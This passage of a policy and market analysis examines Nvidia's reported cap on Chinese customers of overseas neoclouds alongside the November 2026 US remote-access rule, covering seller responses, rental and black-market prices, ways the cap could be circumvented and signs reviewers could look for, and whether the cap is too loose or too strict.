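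A policy statement that BIS issued on 13 May 2025 weakens its case further. In it, BIS warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train AI models for Chinese companies with a military-intelligence or weapons purpose. If all large-scale renting to Chinese companies had already required a licence, a warning limited to these purposes would have been much too narrow.

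#### What the May 2026 guidance left open

The May 2026 guidance gave some data centres temporary relief. Hogan Lovells reports that those that might have received chips without the necessary licence could keep using them "until further notice". The relief was for "bona fide operators". Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items* notes that BIS did not define this term, which could cover several kinds of company. The firm reads the guidance as apparent relief from General Prohibition 10, which forbids companies to use or service goods they know were supplied illegally.

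BIS did not forgive the original shipments. It directed companies to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* (2026) suggests that BIS may expect exporters to review their past transactions.

Providers with large Chinese tenants must apply for a licence to keep serving them after 17 February, and the application will probably show BIS what they supplied before the rule. If they let the leases end instead, they lose the revenue and may still have to answer for the original purchase of the chips.

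### Percentage limits in other US chip rules

The remote access rule does not use a percentage, but two other US chip rules have. Neither limited the share of a provider's customers who could be Chinese, and no account of the cap links Nvidia's 51% figure to either rule.

The closer comparison is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026. The rule would have let trusted companies from the United States and close allies build data centres in many countries without a licence for each shipment. In return, they could have placed no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the group of trusted countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside it. US companies would also have had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

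These limits applied to where the chips were. A company from an allied country with 100,000 identical chips could have put no more than 7,000 of them in Malaysia, even if it rented every one to Malaysian hospitals. Under Nvidia's cap, the same company could put all 100,000 in Malaysia if enough of the business went to non-Chinese customers.

The 50% limit in the January 2026 rule on the H200 compares shipments to one market with shipments to another, so it does not apply to how a data centre in Malaysia or Japan divides its capacity.

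The AI Diffusion Rule settled several points that Nvidia reportedly left vague. Its percentages were of aggregate TPP and covered all the advanced chips owned by a company and its parents and subsidiaries. Companies had to report their chips to the government on 1 February and 1 August each year and keep the records for five years. BIS would measure the 50% limit for US companies on the same two dates.

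## What sellers and cloud providers did, and where the cap is weak

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the remote access rule on 16 November 2026, thirteen days after the Financial Times report, and brought it into force three days later. Most of the reported reactions came after the announcement, when cloud providers had the rule as well as Nvidia's cap to react to.

### From 3 to 18 November

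The Singapore operator complained to the Financial Times about a shortage of non-Chinese customers. The summary published with Udinmwen's article includes a blunter quotation: "It will definitely hurt business."

An operator has an interest in exaggerating the harm from a supplier's rule, but the arithmetic supports the complaint. Suppose a provider planned to rent out 1,000 new B300s, 700 to Chinese companies and 300 to others, and the cap applies to those chips alone. If it can't find more non-Chinese customers, the 300 chips rented to them must make up at least 51% of the total. The provider can then rent only 288 chips to Chinese companies, for a total of 588, and the other 412 stand idle. A B300 rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). At that rate, the idle chips would have earned about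 $28m a year.

The Information's sources did not think Nvidia was enforcing the cap strictly. The accounts from these two weeks include no named provider that turned away a Chinese customer or closed a site because of the cap.

On 9 November Downing reported that the black-market price of a B300 "rack" in China had surged to $2.8m, and that Chinese companies were running short of both rented capacity abroad and Nvidia cards that comply with the export rules. The "rack" was probably an eight-chip server, since its official price was about $600,000. If so, each chip cost $350,000 on the black market, enough to rent a B300 abroad for just over five years at the October rate. A Chinese developer that lost its place in one foreign data centre therefore had good reason to try another before buying smuggled hardware.

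After the US announced the rule, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had not finished examining it. She still predicted strong results because customers wanted far more chips than they could get, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026).

#### China's threat of countermeasures

Beijing responded the same day. A commerce ministry spokesperson said China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

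Both statements were about the US rule, not Nvidia's cap. Beijing had responded to the cap two weeks earlier with a mild appeal for fair treatment. Neither ministry said what it would do. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry also called for consultation and referred to a consensus between the two countries' leaders, who were due to meet within days. The threat may therefore have been partly a bargaining position. On 26 November, Stan still described the countermeasures as threatened, not imposed.

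### From 19 November

#### Chips for resale

On 25 November CNBC reported that an unusually large number of Nvidia GPUs were for sale, including thousands of B300s. Stan writes that CNBC had three sources, one of whom agreed to be named. He was Jack Duhamel, president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI infrastructure. Duhamel and one other source attributed the surge directly to the US rule, and Duhamel said one seller had given GPU Mart that reason. The two unnamed sources said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies.

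*Une offre exceptionnelle de puces d'IA Nvidia de pointe inonde le marché*, a French account of the surge, dates its start to immediately after the 16 November announcement, so some owners did not wait for the rule to take effect. Duhamel runs a marketplace and benefits from publicity about a surge in stock, but he was also well placed to see one.

#### Rents and the search for US customers

The B300's rental price fell about 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index run by Liquid Compute, a New York startup building an exchange for AI computing capacity. Its chief executive, Ronit Jain, told Bloomberg that Asia-Pacific neoclouds with Chinese customers had spare capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US", Stan reports. They were also looking for customers in Western Europe. Jain declined to name the sellers or buyers, and his company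 would earn money from such deals.

The fall was small compared with the rise before it. A B300 had rented for $4.55 a year earlier, so the price was still 58% higher after the fall.

Other evidence suggests scarcity. The Taiwanese newspaper China Times, citing supply chain sources, reported waits of 26 to 40 weeks for new B300 orders and 14 to 26 weeks for GB300s. A local glut and a long queue can exist at the same time. Customers who don't mind where their chips are can rent spare capacity in Johor, but that capacity does little for a company that wants chips in its own building in Texas.

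Malaysia's government also told 117 approved data centre projects to comply with the US rule, according to a Financial Times report that Stan summarises.

#### Sellers' refusal of any Chinese renting

On 26 November CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that sellers of Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they would not sell them any chips if any of the computing power went to Chinese companies. The sources said the sellers set this condition after the US government announced its rule, according to The Korea Daily's *Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

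The word of two unnamed people is not enough to establish the "zero-tolerance policy" and major industry shift that The Korea Daily describes. Neither The Korea Daily nor Stan names the sellers or says how many there are, so a neocloud might still find one with looser terms.

#### Prices in Shenzhen and an offer to Russia

B300 server prices in China seem to have kept rising. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports prices of up to $3.4m per server, five to six times the US price. That is 21% more than the $2.8m of early November, but $3.4m is the top of a range, so the typical price may have risen less.

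Chip prices can rise in Shenzhen while rental prices fall abroad. If Chinese companies can rent fewer chips in Malaysia, more chips sit idle there, and more buyers compete for the few that reach China.

Some of the displaced hardware may go to other restricted countries. In *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*, published on 1 December, Amir (2026) reports that the reseller claimed the servers were ready to ship to Russia. The new US rule had unsettled the reseller. Stan reports that a vendor in Shenzhen also said Russians and Iranians bought Nvidia chips from him. These are sales claims by two traders and do not show how many servers, if any, reached Russia or Iran.

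### Why a seller might refuse all Chinese renting

Nvidia's cap allows a Chinese share of up to 49%, and US law allows some Chinese renting without a licence. The accounts of CNBC's report do not explain why sellers went further, so the explanations below are inferences from the rule and the market.

Legal risk is the most likely reason, because a seller sees only its own part of a data centre. Suppose a neocloud in Japan orders 200 B300s in eight-chip servers for a Chinese tenant. Their total processing performance (TPP) is 10.8 million, below the legal threshold of 12 million. But if another seller has already supplied 50 B300s for a second Chinese tenant in the same building, the total is 13.5 million. The first seller would break the law only if it had "knowledge" of this, but choosing not to ask may not protect it.

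The possible penalty is large compared with the profit. At $600,000 a server, the order is worth $15m. Assuming the seller keeps 5%, it earns $750,000. The maximum civil fine is at least twice the value of the transaction, or $30m, which equals the profit on forty such orders. A 3% chance of a $30m fine is an expected loss of $900,000, which is more than the seller earns.

A total ban is also easier to check, which matters to a small distributor with no compliance department. To apply a 49% limit or a TPP threshold, a seller needs the neocloud's full list of tenants, their parent companies and the number of chips each one uses, and it has to ask again when a tenant changes. Under a total ban, the seller still has to check whether tenants are Chinese, but it can stop once it finds one that is.

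A seller may also fear losing its own supply of chips from Nvidia, which had already shortened its list of approved buyers in Asia and begun asking neoclouds for customer lists. This fear alone would justify a limit somewhat below 49%, but not a limit of zero. The fear becomes a stronger motive if the seller expects Nvidia to tighten the cap, or suspects that nobody at Nvidia will defend a distributor whose customer appears in the news.

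Buyers face long waiting times, so a seller loses little by refusing a neocloud that has Chinese tenants, because it can sell to another buyer. The resale surge suggests that sellers of chips already in Asia could replace such customers less easily.

The Remote Access Security Act may have added to the caution. The House passed it in January, but the Senate has yet to review it. According to The Korea Daily, Nvidia reportedly warned that the act could create serious legal risks for the company, its clients and its distributors.

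Even a total ban on Chinese tenants would not free a seller from every licence. In the five countries that the US rule names, a seller needs a licence for most buyers, whoever their tenants are. If a buyer there has no Chinese tenants, that might at best make the application easier to approve.

### Effects of the cap and effects of the US rule

| Reported development | Date | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
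| Singapore operator's complaint | Reported 3 November | The cap: BIS had not yet announced its rule |
| Black-market price of $2.8m | Reported by 9 November | Unclear: the cap, Nvidia's earlier vetting and action against smuggling could all have contributed |
| China's threat of countermeasures | 17 November | The US rule, which both ministries criticised directly |
| Thousands of B300s for resale | After 16 November | The US rule, according to two of CNBC's sources |
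| Sellers' refusal of any Chinese renting | Reported 26 November | Mainly the US rule: the condition followed its announcement, and the cap allows 49% |
| 7% fall in B300 rents | End of October to 24 November | Impossible to separate |
| Asian data centres seeking US customers | Reported 25 November | Probably mainly the US rule, but the cap gives the same incentive |
| Shenzhen price of up to $3.4m | Reported by 26 November | Impossible to separate |

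Rents fell over a period that included the publication of the cap, the announcement of the rule and the rule's first five days in force. Only the first and last prices are public, so the fall could have begun on 4 November or on 17 November. Daily figures from Liquid Compute's index would narrow down the start date.

Nvidia reportedly told partners about the cap over the months before November, and Jain said rents rose steadily until October. If the cap freed much capacity in those months, other demand more than absorbed it. The rise in rents is consistent with loose enforcement, but also with a strict cap that covered only new leases and so took time to have an effect.

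The search for US customers is also ambiguous, because signing a US tenant both raises a provider's non-Chinese share, which helps it meet the cap, and fills capacity it can no longer rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Jain's reference to excess capacity fits the licence rule better than the cap, because the cap left existing leases alone and should not have emptied many racks within three weeks.

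Even before 16 November, the effect of the cap cannot be separated from that of expected US restrictions, because fear of those restrictions already had Chinese companies trying to reserve capacity in early November.

The cap's own effect would be easiest to see among small providers outside the five named countries that do a high share of their business with Chinese companies but rent them less than 12 million TPP. US law lets these providers continue those rentals, so if they turned Chinese customers away before late November, the cap would be the more likely reason. After that, the sellers' total refusal affects them too. No published account covers this group.

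### Where the cap is weak

#### Concealed ownership

The cap works only if someone can tell which customers are Chinese. Foreign subsidiaries have already caused difficulty, even when their parent companies were well known. Asia Times reports that Chinese companies' units in Singapore and Malaysia bought high-end Nvidia servers freely until BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026. A customer is much harder to classify if its Chinese owner does not appear in any company register.

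A reviewer might notice that the customer is leasing more than it seems able to afford. A new company with few staff and little revenue may commit to thousands of chips, or a third party with no obvious connection to the customer may pay the rent. Neither proves wrongdoing, because many honest AI startups are also small, new and dependent on someone else's money. But honest startups can usually explain who their investors are and what they are training.

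#### Customers divided among related companies

Splitting one Chinese customer into several does not by itself change the Chinese share of a provider's business. If three subsidiaries of a Hangzhou group rent 1,000 chips each, the provider has 3,000 chips in Chinese use, the same as under a single lease. The split weakens the cap only if the provider checks each subsidiary separately and classifies one of them as non-Chinese. If supposedly unrelated tenants share directors, addresses, bank accounts or technical staff, that would be a reason to review them as a group.

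A provider can also split its business between companies. If the cap applies to each legal entity, a group could have one company with mostly Chinese customers and another with none, and Nvidia might see only the second when it receives an order. A large difference between the Chinese share in the ordering company's figures and the share in the group's consolidated accounts would be a sign of this. The group may have an innocent reason for the split, such as using a separate company for each country, so the important question is whether the chips move between the companies after delivery.

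#### Growth in the total

A percentage limit does not set a maximum number of chips. If a provider grows from 10,000 chips to 30,000 and keeps its Chinese share at 49%, its Chinese customers go from 4,900 chips to 14,700 without anyone concealing anything or breaking the cap. The percentage would stay steady while the number of chips rose, which is a good reason to record both.

The cap also limits each provider's Chinese business, not the total a customer can rent across providers. A Chinese developer could rent 4,900 chips from each of five providers, 24,500 in all, without taking any of them over 49%. No single provider would see the total, but Nvidia could if it compared all five customer lists and noticed the same parent company appearing repeatedly. Training one model across five sites is harder than training it at one, but the developer could train separate models at separate sites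 or use the sites to answer users' requests.

The legal threshold avoids the first weakness because it stays at 12 million TPP however large a data centre becomes. It partly shares the second because BIS counts sites together only if they are linked.

#### Existing contracts

The cap reportedly exempts existing leases, so its effect depends on how much Chinese business providers had already signed. Oracle's reported agreement to rent 100,000 chips to Tencent shows how large one exempt contract can be. A provider relying heavily on the exemption would report a Chinese share below 49% on new leases but a much higher share across its whole fleet.

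The exemption also benefits anyone who signed early or can extend an old contract. Reviewers could look for a cluster of long leases signed just before the provider heard of the cap, or for amendments that add many more chips to an old agreement. Early signing is not suspicious in itself, since many companies wanted capacity in 2026.

This weakness shrinks as leases expire, and US law may shrink it faster because the licence deadline of 17 February 2027 also applies to old leases.

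### Is the cap too loose or too strict?

#### The case that 49% is too much

A 49% share of a large data centre is enough to train a powerful model. Suppose a provider rents 4,900 of its 10,000 B300s to one Chinese developer. Each chip can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ dense 16-bit operations per second. If training achieves 40% of that speed, a run of 90 days gives:

4,900 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations

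The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer could run more than three times that many operations in a single quarter without putting the provider over the cap.

Defenders of the cap can reply that Nvidia had no legal duty to limit this business, since US law set no ceiling until November, and that a limit it could apply immediately was better than none. Even a loose cap removed some capacity from Chinese developers if Nvidia enforced it. This is a fair defence of the cap as a first step, but a weak one if the aim was to stop Chinese companies from training large models.

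The US rule now restricts much of the large-scale training that the cap did not. The 4,900 B300s amount to about 265 million TPP, 22 times the threshold, so supplying them for this purpose requires a licence. The 222 B300s that stay within the threshold would take more than five years to do the same training. How much large-scale training continues therefore depends mostly on how many licences BIS grants.

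A tighter limit could also shift the business elsewhere instead of ending it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to consider renting in the United States, and favoured restricting both at once. The cap reportedly applies worldwide, but the largest providers, many of them American, can take on the most Chinese business under it because they have so many other customers. A Chinese developer that a small Malaysian neocloud turns away might go to a US cloud company instead.

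#### The case that the cap is too strict

The opposite criticism is that the cap makes US suppliers lose customers and pushes China towards its own chips. Nvidia came close to this view in November, when it argued publicly that American infrastructure has to win worldwide. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips writes its software for them and brings revenue to a US company. If it can no longer rent enough, it has more reason to adapt its software to Chinese chips, and it may not switch back.

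Losing customers to the cap probably hurt Nvidia little while chips were scarce. Long delivery times and Kress's remark about demand suggest that if a neocloud in Singapore ordered fewer B300s because of the cap, another buyer would take them. The neocloud could not replace its lost tenants as easily, so the losses fell mainly on Asian operators. They would reach Nvidia only if the spare capacity and lower rents spread into a general glut.

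One reply on Chinese chips is that Beijing was already pushing companies towards them. It banned foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres. Its internet regulator also told companies to stop testing an Nvidia chip and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses*. Nvidia had designed that chip to stay outside the US restrictions, and several companies had indicated they would buy tens of thousands.

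That episode also supports the critics to some extent. The companies wanted the Nvidia chips, and only an order from their government stopped them. Neither of Beijing's reported measures covered chips in foreign data centres, so Chinese developers could keep using Nvidia hardware by renting it abroad. Nvidia's cap restricted this rental demand, which Beijing had left open.

How much this helps Chinese chipmakers depends on whether they can supply enough good chips. Prices in Shenzhen suggest that they could not in November, since a buyer with a satisfactory domestic alternative would be unlikely to pay five times the US price for a B300 server. In the short term, the cap probably left some Chinese developers with less computing power. Over several years, it could also give Chinese chipmakers more customers and more money to improve their products, though the US rule will have a much larger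 effect if BIS refuses most licences.
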